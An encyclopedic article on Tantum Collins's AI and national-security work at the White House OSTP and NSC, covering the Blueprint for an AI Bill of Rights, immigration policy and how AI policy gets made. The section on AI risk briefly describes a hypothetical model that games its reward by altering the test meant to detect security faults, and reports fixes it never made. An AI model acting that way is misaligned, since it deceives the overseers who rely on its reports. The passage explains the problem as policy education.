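# Tantum Collins and AI policy at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy

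## What was Tantum Collins's job at the White House science office?

Tantum Collins, who goes by Teddy, is a researcher and former US official. Under President Joe Biden he worked on artificial intelligence and national security at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and technology. He came from DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory. After leaving OSTP he spent some months out of government, then returned to the White House to handle AI at the National Security Council (NSC). Neither post was near the top of its organisation. Collins matters to students of AI policy mostly because he gave a three-hour interview in 2023, between the two jobs, on how the US government deals with AI. People in such jobs rarely speak about it publicly at that length.

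### The office

OSTP is part of the Executive Office of the President, the staffs and councils that work directly for the president. Congress created it in 1976. A February 2023 Congressional Research Service report places it alongside two advisory bodies, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and the National Science and Technology Council. According to the American Institute of Physics guide *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, OSTP runs the National Science and Technology Council, where the science agencies coordinate their policies through committees, and helps develop those agencies' budgets and priorities.

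OSTP has no large research budget of its own and no general power to regulate companies. Departments and agencies such as Energy, Commerce and Defense have the research money and the legal powers. OSTP can draft a plan, call a meeting or advise the president, but an agency, the president or Congress has to act to put its proposals into effect.

The NSC is a separate body in the same Executive Office. Formally, it is a council of the president and senior cabinet members, but people usually use the name to mean its White House staff, who coordinate foreign and security policy across the government. Collins thought the NSC staff were closer to senior leaders' decisions than OSTP's staff were, and less inclined toward long-range planning.

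OSTP was growing fast when Collins worked there, largely by adding people it did not pay. Bravender and Brugger (2022), in *Meet the climate and energy wonks in Biden's embattled science office*, reported that it had 22 full-time employees in 2021 and that Biden had asked Congress to fund 46 for 2023. Its staff list of 13 May 2022 had 140 names. Much of the difference came from officials on loan from other agencies and fellows paid by outside organisations. OSTP had long used fellows, but the practice drew new scrutiny that year after Politico reported on the influence of Eric Schmidt, the billionaire former head of Google, over the office. No biography of Collins gives the terms of his employment at OSTP.

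The office's leadership was also unsettled. Eric Lander, Biden's first OSTP director, left in early 2022 after allegations that he had created a toxic workplace. The White House (2022) then divided his work between Alondra Nelson, who performed the duties of director, and the geneticist Francis Collins, who became the president's science adviser. The Senate confirmed a permanent successor, Arati Prabhakar, on 22 September 2022. Bravender and Brugger described low morale and staff turnover across the office, although the head of its energy division told them that her own team had not slowed down. There is no record of how much any of this affected the national security team, where Tantum Collins worked.

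### Before the White House

*Tantum Collins*, a biography from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, lists his first degree in global affairs from Yale and his master's degrees in international relations and politics from Cambridge and in philosophy of science from the London School of Economics, but no science degree. It also describes him as proficient in Mandarin. In 2014 he and the retired general Stanley McChrystal co-wrote *Team of Teams*, a bestseller about how Joint Special Operations Command, a US military headquarters, reorganised itself during the fight against Al Qaeda in Iraq.

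Collins took his interest in how large organisations work to DeepMind. The fullest account of his years there is his interview *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). He said he joined knowing almost nothing about AI, moved through several roles, and was a research scientist when he left after five and a half years. By then he led a team called Meta-Research, which used machine learning and other tools to inform the laboratory's strategy and management.

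Much of the team's data was bibliometric, meaning records of papers, their authors, their institutions and the conferences that accepted them. The team used these records to try to work out which branches of machine learning were rising or falling, which of them suited DeepMind, where new talent was graduating, and how laboratories and countries compared. It also built tools for the staff, including one by a colleague named Adam Liska that recommended papers. The software used DeepMind's internal project-management system to find out what people were working on, and converted that information into an embedding, a list of numbers that places a text as a point in a space where texts on similar subjects lie close together. It then looked for the new papers nearest to each person's or project's point.

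Collins was cautious about whether the paper tool had helped. Researchers praised it and often clicked through to what it offered, but DeepMind had too few users for a large randomised comparison that could measure the gain. A sister tool paired colleagues for lunch if they had related interests but had not worked together. It ran until the pandemic, and people told him they enjoyed it, though he conceded that they may just have enjoyed having lunch together.

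Analysts also count papers and patents to compare American and Chinese AI research, and here Collins's work at DeepMind overlapped with his policy work. He held a non-resident fellowship at CSET, whose data team had merged scattered records of papers, patents and institutions into datasets for researchers. (CSET's own page lists him only as a "Research Fellow".) Collins told Wiblin and Harris that all three of his AI jobs, at DeepMind, at CSET and in government, had partly involved research on China's AI capabilities, intentions and legislation. Of everything in his earlier career, this research is the most obviously relevant to why a White House national security team would want him.

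### The post at OSTP

Collins was Assistant Director for Technology Strategy at OSTP in 2021 and 2022, according to Wiblin and Harris. His profile at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, gives the same job title and adds that he "oversaw a portfolio of issues related to AI and national security". But his author page at Penguin Random House, his publisher, gives the title as Assistant Director for Technology *Policy*.

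"Strategy" has better support. The GovAI profile refers to the 2023–24 academic year as still to come, so it dates from 2023, within months of his departure. The publisher's page is later, since it describes his second White House job as over. But biographical notes like these usually start from what their subject supplies, so two sources against one is weaker evidence than it looks.

For now, the evidence for Collins's title comes from the biographies, though an official staff list would be better. OSTP (2023) lists its staff as of 2 October 2023, but Collins had left by then and is not on it, and nobody listed holds either version of the title. The closest match in subject is Ben Buchanan, Assistant Director for Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence. The list of 13 May 2022 dates from well within Collins's time at the office and could settle the matter, but Bravender and Brugger, who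 used it, named only the climate and energy staff. The difference between the two versions matters little, because both describe the same sort of job.

Under Biden, each assistant director at OSTP covered a subject and ranked below the deputy directors, who headed divisions. By law, the office has a director and up to four associate directors, all of whom need Senate approval, according to AIP. Nearly forty people on the OSTP roster of October 2023 had "assistant director" somewhere in their titles, for subjects including polar sciences, nanotechnology, internet access and space security. The national security division then had a deputy director, Steve Welby, and a principal assistant director, Lala Qadir, who was also its chief of staff.

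According to GovAI's profile, Collins oversaw a "portfolio", which most naturally means a set of topics he was responsible for. It doesn't necessarily mean he had a budget or staff, and there is no public sign of either. Collins described the daily work as "very operational", in contrast to the political philosophy he took up afterwards. In scattered remarks, he has mentioned coordination with the European Union and some work on high-skilled immigration, alongside the research on China.

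He stayed for 12 months, probably from late 2021 to late 2022. Those dates are consistent with "2021 and 2022" and with the interview, apparently recorded in July 2023, in which he agreed that he had left in 2022 and said it was "about six months ago". A year was short by the standards of DeepMind but not by those of the White House, where Collins put the typical stay at 12 to 24 months. A significant share of the people who were there when he arrived left before he did.

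### Democracy research and the return to government

Collins spent about the next six months in London studying what machine learning could do for democratic government. He worried about a growing imbalance between governments, which make far more decisions than they did a century or two ago, and voters, who still guide them through occasional ballots that carry very little information. AI might widen the gap by adding to what a state can do, or narrow it by giving citizens a richer way to say what they want. He thought the second possibility needed deliberate research because nothing guaranteed it. He worked with a Harvard research network under the political philosopher Danielle Allen, and GovAI lists him as an affiliate of the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs public consultations on AI.

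Collins told Wiblin and Harris that he had tentatively accepted an academic fellowship. His GovAI profile lists him as a fellow in residence at Harvard's Edmond and Lily Safra Center for 2023–24. He had not intended to return to the White House so soon, but he agreed that people had persuaded him, and he expected to start another AI policy role there "in just a few weeks". If the recording does date from July, he expected to start in about August 2023.

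He did not say in the interview which part of the White House he was joining. According to the Penguin Random House page, he became Director for Technology and National Security at the NSC, where he handled AI issues. His absence from OSTP's October roster is consistent with that. The title "Director" also sounds more senior than it is. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the NSC had given the same title to Garrett Berntsen, a data officer on loan from the State Department. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's speaker biography *Tarun Chhabra*, Chhabra was *Senior* Director for Technology and National Security. Chhabra had also been a fellow at CSET.

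The date Collins left the NSC is not public. According to the publisher's page, he held the job during the Biden administration, so he left by 20 January 2025. The same page lists his current job as chief executive of an AI research startup, but doesn't name the company or give the date he joined or founded it.

### The two interviews

Nearly everything known about what Collins did and thought at OSTP comes from Collins himself. The main source is his interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to work on large global problems. The interview was published on 12 October 2023 but recorded earlier, apparently in July. Wiblin mentions that "a few days ago" OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling superintelligent systems, which OpenAI announced on 5 July. Collins mentions a round of amendments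 to the EU's AI Act in the past month, and the European Parliament had voted on its amendments on 14 June.

In the interview, Collins described the government as it stood before Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, so his account does not reflect the many new tasks the order gave departments and agencies. He had also watched the government from outside for the first half of 2023. For instance, he said he knew only what was public about Chinese regulation that year.

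Collins said he was speaking "100% as a private citizen", but he was weeks away from starting a new White House job. He couldn't discuss anything classified, and he had reasons to be tactful about his future colleagues. He was still willing to criticize the government, and complained about its internal documentation, including the instructions for the office printer. He also hedged a good deal, and said his view of official attitudes to AI risk was based on "the sliver of things that I've seen".

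Wiblin's questions also shaped the record. He told Collins that his own interest in extinction risk gave him a very unrepresentative sample of opinion, and he steered much of the conversation towards worst cases. Long stretches cover China, public consultation and political theory. Collins mentions his own tasks at OSTP mostly in passing.

The second interview is on Unsupervised Learning, a podcast whose hosts include two partners at the venture capital firm Redpoint. It appeared between 16 May 2023, when OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman gave the congressional testimony it covers, and 12 October, the date of the 80,000 Hours page that links to it. It is roughly a third as long as the first interview, and the chapter on working in government lasts about six minutes.

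## What did the office do on AI in 2021 and 2022, and what was Collins's part?

Three groups at OSTP worked on AI when Collins was there, according to his 2023 interview with Wiblin and Harris: a small group devoted entirely to AI, the science and society team, and the national security team, where he worked. He said they worked together a fair amount but had somewhat different priorities. OSTP's best-documented AI projects of those two years belonged to the other two teams, so Collins's own work is much harder to describe than the office's.

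### The AI office and the research computing plan

The small AI group was presumably the National AI Initiative Office. OSTP set it up on 12 January 2021, eight days before Biden became president, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *White House launches the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office* (2021). The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress had just passed, gave it a firm legal basis. The Trump White House said the office would coordinate AI research and policy across the government and be responsible for carrying out the national AI strategy. Its founding director was Lynne Parker, the deputy US chief technology officer. The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, made up of officials from several agencies, was to oversee it, according to ACM SIGAI's *OSTP News* (2021).

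The Act also wrote into law several tasks that the White House had begun on its own authority, such as regular updates to the federal plan for AI research and a yearly tally of what the government spends on it. It called for a plan for a National AI Research Resource, a shared supply of computing power and data for researchers.

On 10 June 2021 OSTP and the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic research, announced a task force to write that plan (*The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force*, 2021). Its 12 members came in equal numbers from government, universities and private organisations. It first met on 28 July, with Parker as one of its two chairs (White House, *Readout of the First National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Meeting*, 2021). It held 11 public meetings and released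 its final report on 24 January 2023 (White House, *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report*, 2023). As an advisory committee, it could recommend a research resource but could not create or pay for one.

Nothing on record connects Collins to either project. Both began before he arrived, and the final report appeared after he left. The task force worked throughout his year at OSTP, but he did not mention it to Wiblin.

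### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

OSTP's best-known AI document of the period is the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published on 4 October 2022. *White House Releases Long-Awaited “AI Bill of Rights” Document* (2022), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, says the office had announced the project a year earlier. OSTP's announcement of the release, *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, 2022), describes a year of panels, listening sessions and meetings with hundreds of people, from high school students to chief executives.

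The full text, OSTP's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, has five principles:

- **Safe and effective systems.** Developers should test systems before releasing them, monitor them afterwards, and be prepared to withdraw them or not release them at all.
- **Algorithmic discrimination protections.** Systems should not treat people worse without justification because of their race, sex, age, disability or another characteristic that the law protects.
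- **Data privacy.** Systems should collect only the data they strictly need, and people should have a say in how others use data about them.
- **Notice and explanation.** People should know when an automated system is in use, and how and why it contributed to a decision that affects them.
- **Human alternatives, consideration and fallback.** People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can put a mistake right.

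Despite the title, the principles cover any automated system, whether or not it uses AI, that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources and services. OSTP reasoned that technical definitions of AI change quickly and that much simpler software can do the same harm.

OSTP's *Notice and Explanation*, part of the handbook that accompanies the principles, illustrates one of them with the case of an older client with disabilities. The client lost home care that had been paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The client's lawyer could not find out why until a witness revealed at a court hearing that the state had recently adopted a new algorithm to decide who was eligible.

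Under the notice and explanation principle, the state would have told the client about the algorithm before using it. It would have published a plain-language description of how the system worked, naming the organisation that designed it and the one using it. It would have given the client its reasons with the decision or soon afterwards, in a form that helped the client contest it. The principle is stricter when a risk assessment finds that the stakes are high, as it presumably would for home care. The state should then use only a fully transparent model, one whose whole behaviour it can explain in advance. An interpretation worked out after the decision would not be enough. Taken literally, this requirement would exclude much of modern machine learning from such decisions.

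Some of this was already law in particular fields. Lenders, for example, must give reasons when they refuse someone credit. The Blueprint extended the idea to other fields, but only as advice. OSTP's *About this Document* describes the Blueprint as a white paper that "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy".

Two further provisions in the disclaimer meant that the Blueprint had least force in the area Collins's team covered. It did not settle what position the United States would take in international negotiations, so an official dealing with Europe could not present it as the American position. It also left national security and defence largely to separate policies, such as the Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, which the Blueprint could inform "where feasible".

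Any legal force came from the agencies. On the day of the Blueprint's release, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022) listed more than a dozen current or planned agency actions. The Department of Health and Human Services had proposed a rule against discrimination by algorithms in clinical decisions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had confirmed that lenders owe applicants specific reasons even if they use a model too complex to understand. Other items were promises of guidance, and some were months old, including advice from May 2022 on hiring algorithms and disability. The list is better read as related work than as results of the Blueprint. OSTP had a direct part in one item, helping to coordinate public inventories of the AI systems that agencies use, excluding classified and sensitive ones.

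Collins did not claim any part in writing the Blueprint, and told Wiblin and Harris that the science and society team produced it. The announcement supports this, since Alondra Nelson led that division and Ami Fields-Meyer was its chief of staff. IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* names another contributor, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had been an assistant director at OSTP. The teams worked closely together, so Collins may well have seen or commented on drafts, but no source says he did.

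### What Collins thought of it

Collins said he "very much liked" the Blueprint and that raising concerns of the kind it covers was unequivocally good, but he saw it as a drawback that no company making AI products had to follow any of it. He expected the country would eventually want to put the Blueprint's aims into law or regulation. Wiblin asked whether the plan had always been to start with a voluntary framework and add binding rules once people understood the technology better. Collins wasn't sure the government had an agreed position. He said many people inside and outside government hoped for that outcome, while others wanted to leave matters to the market, and he was "a little bit more in the former camp". He didn't say which of the principles should become law first or which agency should enforce them.

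He also pointed out that the Blueprint deals overwhelmingly with the everyday effects of systems that exist now or will soon, and that the alignment of superintelligence, meaning how to keep systems far more capable than people to the goals their makers intend, is "almost entirely absent". He said the same of the EU's AI Act, and presented the omission more as a limit on the documents' purpose than as a fault. *Summary of the AI Bill of Rights and Policy Implications*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the Blueprint's general definition seems broad enough for very advanced AI, but that its list of examples has no text-generating systems like GPT. OSTP published the Blueprint about eight weeks before ChatGPT came out.

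Collins was right about the subject matter. But the requirements in the Blueprint's first principle, which include testing systems before release, evaluating them independently and being able to withdraw them, would make as much sense for a highly capable model as for an algorithm that assesses benefit claims. Someone worried about alignment would find the Blueprint incomplete but could still use parts of it.

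Business groups objected to turning the recommendations into rules, the step Collins hoped would come next. In a statement carried by WRAL TechWire, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that some of the recommendations, if they became rules, "could handcuff America's ability to compete on the global stage". It mainly complained that the definition of an automated system was so broad that basic computing could face the same oversight as highly complex decision systems. It preferred voluntary, risk-based frameworks like the one NIST was then developing.

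The Chamber was right that the definition was broad, but OSTP had made it broad on purpose, and a simple formula can end someone's home care as easily as a complex one. The worry about cost is harder to dismiss. The Blueprint calls for a lot of testing, documentation and reporting, and its only general limit is that these measures should be proportionate to the possible harm. A regulator would have to turn that limit into thresholds that companies could apply, and until someone proposed them, nobody could say how much the rules would slow innovation. Collins raised the worry about innovation when he discussed the AI Act. He had seen no definitive sign that the Act would discourage innovation, but said he didn't have much confidence in his views on it.

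### What became of the Blueprint

For a while, federal policy moved in the direction Collins wanted. ATARC's *Unpacking OSTP's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2024) describes Biden's October 2023 executive order as extending the Blueprint's recommendations, with testing and reporting by companies and support from federal agencies. According to Roll Call's *Trump reboots AI policy* (2025), the order required developers of advanced AI to share safety test results with the government before release. It was also meant to protect civil and labour rights. Testing before release, which is part of the Blueprint's first principle, therefore became an obligation for some companies.

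The order lasted less than 15 months. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order without Congress's approval, and Donald Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, according to *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley. His stated reason was close to the Chamber's. He said the order had hindered innovation and imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control".

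The Blueprint had never been in force, so there was nothing comparable to revoke. The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* described it as "likely no longer operative", which fairly describes its standing with the new administration. *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI*, an article sympathetic to state regulation, reported that the White House had immediately removed the document from its website. The text is still available in the Biden White House's online archive.

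The same article credits the Blueprint with a "profound influence" on state and local AI rules. That is plausible, because state legislatures can write its non-binding principles into law, but it is a strong claim from a source that favours such rules. A later Trump order, number 14365, also targets state regulation that the administration sees as burdensome and fragmented, according to *Executive Order 14148*, a summary by the law firm Taft. The AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*, last reviewed in May 2026, dates an order of that kind to December 2025 and describes federal AI policy as completely reoriented since Biden left office. Collins's hope that the Blueprint would lead to federal law now looks much less likely to be fulfilled than when he spoke.

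### Europe, China and the rest of the portfolio

Collins's clearest link to a particular area of OSTP's work is his statement to Wiblin and Harris that he "did do a fair amount of coordination work with the EU on AI issues". He did not name the forum, his counterparts or any results. The most likely forum is the Trade and Technology Council, which the United States and the EU created in 2021 to coordinate technology policy and which took up trustworthy AI, but officials also had other ways to talk to the EU. The work apparently did not make him a specialist in the AI Act. He said he could not claim to have read all of it, and he thought there were several thousand proposed amendments.

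He gave even less detail about his research on China. No public OSTP document on the subject carries his name, but this does not show how much he wrote, because a national security team's analysis of a rival mostly stays inside the government. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, probably the most consequential US government action on Chinese AI that year. Collins discussed those export controls at some length in the interview but never said he had worked on them.

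OSTP was also working in 2022 on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data or train a model on it without exposing the personal records it contains. In 2023, Collins recommended more work on these methods, citing hospital scans and an open-source project as examples. He did not mention working on them himself at the White House.

Collins was more definite about what he had not done. He gave no congressional briefings and said he knew almost nothing about Congress beyond what was in the news. When Wiblin asked who in the government could step in at an AI laboratory during an emergency, Collins cautioned that he had not worked directly on the question. These disclaimers make the rest of his account easier to believe, since a former official trying to exaggerate his role would be unlikely to volunteer them. They also fit his description of the job as operational.

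### High-skilled immigration

Collins said he "knew basically nothing" about high-skilled immigration before he joined OSTP, where he "ended up working on a few issues related to this". The main public event in that field during his probable time there was the release of a White House fact sheet on foreign scientists and engineers, *Biden-Harris Administration Actions to Attract STEM Talent*, on 21 January 2022.

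The measures came from the Department of Homeland Security and the State Department. *DHS Announces New Initiatives to Attract, Retain Foreign STEM Talent*, by the US law firm Barnes & Thornburg, describes the main ones. Homeland Security added 22 degree fields to the list that lets foreign graduates of American universities stay and work longer on their student visas. It also explained how scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs could qualify for the O-1, a temporary visa for people of extraordinary ability, or for a national interest waiver, which lets someone apply for permanent residence without a job offer.

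These changes took effect without a vote in Congress, which also limited what they could achieve. Dellon (2022) pointed out in *Biden Administration Actions to Attract ‘International STEM Talent’ and Increase Global Competition*, written for the American Immigration Council, that the immigration service was slow to process applications and that Congress had capped the number of immigrant visas. Clearer guidance can help a researcher qualify for permanent residence, but it does not shorten the wait. Whether OSTP helped prepare the package is unconfirmed, and Collins did not say that it was among the issues he worked on.

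Collins argued that immigration reform is close to an obvious gain. He called the desire of huge numbers of people to move to the United States a "latent superpower", and said the country wastes it with a system so confusing and restrictive that many who would contribute a great deal cannot get in. He also argued that the countries emigrants leave often benefit too, despite the usual worry about brain drain, because emigrants send home money and knowledge and keep working with colleagues there.

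He thought political bargaining was the obstacle. His sense was that both parties favour more high-skilled immigration, but each withholds agreement because it knows the other wants it and hopes to get something else in return. In his example, the left asks for more asylum seekers to be let in and the right asks for a border wall. If he is right, winning more support for the policy would not be enough to pass it. His account fits the measures of January 2022, which changed what officials could change on their own and left the visa caps alone. But it is an impression, and he said himself that he saw little of Congress.

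Collins also conceded that more foreign researchers might speed up work on AI capabilities, so the policy is "not robust to every single worldview". Wiblin had asked for ideas that several camps in the AI debate could support and the others could at least tolerate. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast to be safe might not tolerate this one. Collins still called it "quite close to being a no-brainer", but he did not estimate how large the acceleration might be or how many of the newcomers would work on safety instead.

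## How does Collins say AI policy is made inside the US government?

Collins said that many government offices each handled some part of AI, but none was responsible for all of it. He told Wiblin and Harris in a 2023 interview that he knew of no clear coordinating body. He said more about how people get things done in such a system and which AI risks officials will listen to.

Two other insiders have described the same offices. Dean Ball was OSTP's senior policy adviser for AI for a few months in 2025, under Trump, and the main drafter of the administration's AI Action Plan. Ben Buchanan worked in Biden's White House from 2021 to 2025, finally as special adviser for AI. Ball's account is the better check on Collins's because Ball served a different president, while Buchanan and Collins had both been fellows at CSET and later wrote an essay together, *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins,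 2025).

### Who handles AI

Collins first described the White House where, in addition to OSTP's three groups, the NSC had a technology team that dealt with a good deal of AI. He then turned to the departments and agencies, which all had "equities" in AI, the Washington word for a stake in a decision.

The National Science Foundation pays for AI research, and the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies run their own AI projects. The Department of Energy's role surprised Collins, who thought before he joined the government that it did "wind farms and things". It runs the national laboratories and handles much of the country's nuclear development and security, which gives it a very large budget and a lot of authority. Congress had put AI provisions into some enormous bills. Collins believed both chambers had groups working on AI, but he wasn't sure what they did.

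He also said that NIST "does regulatory stuff", which is misleading because, as he had explained earlier in the interview, companies can ignore most NIST guidance. At an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank, Buchanan called NIST "totally non-regulatory" and said that companies worked with its AI Safety Institute entirely voluntarily (*International AI Policy*, 2024).

Collins gave three reasons why nobody was in charge. AI was new to government. It was also too general to fit the subjects into which government divides its work, since a single chatbot might give medical advice, write malicious code and screen job applicants, and so concern health, security and employment officials at once. Finally, government had not driven the previous decade of progress in machine learning. Buchanan expanded on this last reason. The Defense Department had paid for much of the early work on nuclear weapons,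 space flight, radar and microprocessors, and he thought this gave officials an understanding of those technologies and some power to shape them. Officials have much less of either with advanced AI.

Buchanan saw more unity in the results than Collins's description suggests. When his interviewer mentioned a complaint that Biden's main AI documents read like the work of different administrations, Buchanan replied that "the same people" had written them. That can't be literally true of every document, since he also credited Alondra Nelson's OSTP team with the Blueprint. But a small group of officials who know each other can coordinate policy even if no office is assigned to do so.

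Collins's list also leaves out the White House chief of staff, which is a large omission. Buchanan, who worked in the chief of staff's office by 2024, said the government moves much faster when that office cares about something. Ball said in an exit interview, Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, that when an agency is blocking a policy and OSTP can't settle the matter directly, the next step is to call the chief of staff. Collins, an assistant director with one year at OSTP, may seldom have seen this happen.

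### OSTP and the NSC

Collins's example of OSTP's longer-range work was a plan for how the government should fund cures for a disease. He thought being close to senior leaders gave NSC staff more immediate influence but left them reacting to events. He called these claims "huge generalisations" and made them before he had worked at the NSC. His author's note in *The AI Grand Bargain* says he served there from 2023 to 2025.

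Ball agrees that the NSC had more power than OSTP. He told Statecraft that OSTP had "no formal power" and usually ended up as the NSC's "little brother", especially on technology. He had asked former OSTP staff from every administration back to Bill Clinton's second term how they coped with this. A common answer was to befriend their NSC counterparts and take on some of their work.

Ball's experience fits the rest of the contrast less well. In an essay for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he wrote that a new White House adviser might have 20 or 30 minutes to think about the requests that arrive on the first morning, closer to ten by the second week and five at most by the end of the first month. His examples of requests include approving a State Department official's speech within two hours and advising a department on how to spend $27 million it had left over. Ball wrote a long-range strategy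 at OSTP, but he had done most of the research before he joined. He concluded that the White House was a poor place to develop new ideas.

Staff numbers may explain part of the difference. Ball thought OSTP had 25 or 30 people when he left, and he had heard it had about 150 under Biden. A bigger office can spare more people for long projects, but Collins's job was operational even though he worked in the bigger office.

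The NSC's staff could plan well ahead. Buchanan said the October 2022 restrictions on chip sales to China began with a group of officials, including himself and the NSC's Tarun Chhabra, who saw how much AI depended on computing power and how strong a position the United States and its partners had in supplying it. The national security adviser and the president listened and agreed, some weeks before ChatGPT appeared. This is hard to call reactive, but it supports Collins's view that senior leaders listened to NSC staff. It also fits Ball's view of where ideas come from, because Buchanan had published his argument about computing power as a professor, before joining the government.

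A president's team can change the balance between the two offices quickly. In late May 2025 Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and head of the NSC, reorganised the NSC, and much of its AI work passed to OSTP by default. Ball thought this made OSTP stronger inside the White House but perhaps weaker in dealings with the departments, because a cabinet secretary can more easily resist a White House coalition that doesn't include the NSC.

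### How the work gets done

As a newcomer to government, Collins was most struck by how hard it was to find out how anything worked. When he joined Google, he found videos, documents and code notebooks that explained everything from the physical infrastructure to which team did what. In government, most of this kind of knowledge was in people's heads. Newcomers picked it up in private conversations over coffee, and often needed an introduction first. Organisation charts were a poor guide to power, because some groups that sounded "totally random and boring" had a lot of it and some important-sounding ones had little.

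Collins attributed this mostly to old habits, and partly to officials who kept knowledge to themselves because it gave them an advantage. He thought secrecy justified only a small part of it. Ball described a legal pressure that Collins did not mention. OSTP counts as an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, so the president's opponents can ask to see what its staff write on unclassified official systems. This gives staff a good reason to talk over coffee instead.

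Ball handled the problem much as Collins recommended. He visited the agencies he would work with most. He also learned that job titles below the top rank mattered little, and that people gained influence by being useful in meetings.

Ball's account of the AI Action Plan follows a single policy from first idea to signature, which Collins did not do, and it explains how an office without formal powers can still get its way. Trump ordered the plan in his first days in office, and OSTP led the writing. By late April 2025 Ball had a draft that was about three-quarters the same as the published version. He then spent two and a half months getting the agencies to agree to it.

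Ball sent each agency only the passages of the plan that concerned it, so the review became 20 to 40 simultaneous negotiations. Other White House offices saw the full text about a month before its release on 23 July. The agencies saw the full text at the last minute, and Ball asked them to approve only their own parts. He wanted to prevent leaks and to stop the entire government from commenting on everything, but this also gave agencies little chance to object to the plan as a whole. When two agencies' comments conflicted, the person who "holds the pen" chose between them, and for most of the process that was Ball.

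Turnover makes the lack of written guidance worse. Collins said that some civil servants spend their whole careers in one department, while White House staff stay for 12 to 24 months, often because they are on loan from an agency, and leave soon after learning how the place works. Wiblin suggested that permanent officials could simply wait for unwelcome short-term staff to leave. Collins did not disagree, and added that mixing the two groups must produce a lot of miscommunication.

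His range fits some later officials. Sriram Krishnan, Trump's AI policy adviser, announced in June 2026 that he would leave after 18 months, according to *White House AI Adviser Krishnan to Step Down* (2026). Ball left much sooner, and Buchanan stayed about four years, but in several jobs.

Collins also thought a security clearance made a real difference for anyone who wanted to influence national security. The most senior officials all have clearances and want to know as much as possible, so the meetings and briefing papers closest to their decisions tend to include classified material "whether necessarily or not", though he did not think many decisions depended on it. Someone without a clearance can't attend those meetings, however much they know about AI. Having a clearance also makes a person easier to hire for later jobs that require one.

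To get a clearance, applicants list their foreign contacts and travel, and then answer investigators' questions. Collins suspected that the process was biased towards refusal, because an official who approves one spy will be blamed, while one who turns away fifty experts on Chinese politics won't. He admitted he had never seen the process from the other side. Collins had described the exclusion of people as a side effect of secrecy, but Ball said it was sometimes deliberate. He said officials sometimes classify a policy discussion to keep people out of the room, by moving it to a secure facility that some agencies may not have.

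This was the opposite of Collins's experience at DeepMind, where researchers wanted to publish papers at conferences and the office layout made it easy for people to work together. In government, he said, "the cooler your work is, the less you can tell people about it". Ball missed being able to post a half-formed idea online and learn from the replies. The official substitute was a formal request for comments. The request for the Action Plan drew just over 10,000 comments, and Ball found a small number of them extremely useful.

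### How officials hear about AI risk

Collins said that officials had paid much more attention to AI risks over the previous couple of years, but that how a risk was described still affected how seriously they took it. It was easy to get them to take misuse seriously. US security agencies have tracked for decades which foreign states could make biological or chemical weapons, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 they built a large system for tracking terrorist groups. The Covid pandemic made officials more alert to disease. The government therefore already has people whose job is to deal with questions such as whether a terrorist group could use an AI model to help make a pathogen.

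Misalignment had no such obvious place within government. Collins warned against opening with the "paperclipper", a thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paperclips kills everyone to make more of them, because most policymakers would probably not take the speaker very seriously. He thought they would recognise the same worry as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) but has different aims or follows instructions too literally. For example, if a manager rewards staff for the number of reports they write, they will write many, but the reports may not be good.

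Suppose a department wants an AI system to repair security faults in its software, and the developer trains the system by rewarding it whenever a test stops detecting a fault. An engineer might warn that the reward is only a proxy for secure software, and that a capable model may learn to exploit the difference, for instance by altering the test. One could explain this to an official by comparing the model to a contractor who is paid for every fault he reports as fixed. The contractor will be tempted to report repairs he hasn't made, so the department needs inspectors who do not rely on his word.

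The official's version requires no knowledge of machine learning and suggests something the department can do, but it also makes the problem sound more manageable. A human contractor fears prosecution and works at a pace that inspectors can follow. People who worry about extinction think a very capable AI system might be under neither constraint, and an official can accept the comparison with a contractor without accepting this.

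Collins said many more officials cared about particular failures, such as a model turning out racist when nobody intended it, than would call alignment a serious general problem. He therefore advised technical experts to read political news and policy documents to learn how officials describe things, to cut jargon and philosophical abstraction, and to connect their point to incentives their listeners already have. He also thought language models could help by explaining technical ideas in terms familiar to, say, a lawyer.

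Collins used competition with China as his example of an incentive. If officials were going to think in those terms anyway, an expert could tell them that leading the world in AI safety would bring scientific prestige and a reputation for reliable products. He acknowledged that this works "if you are willing to cheapen yourself a little bit" and warned against taking it too far.

An expert who sells safety as a way to win risks more than embarrassment, because they have little left to say when a precaution would reduce the country's lead. Collins said elsewhere in the interview that people also use the rivalry with China to argue that the United States must not slow down. Buchanan argued in 2024 that the conflict between safety and speed is mostly an illusion, because "you can go faster when you go safer". He cited the railways, where safety standards reduced accidents and trains got faster.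 That may be true of many standards, but it can't be true of every precaution.

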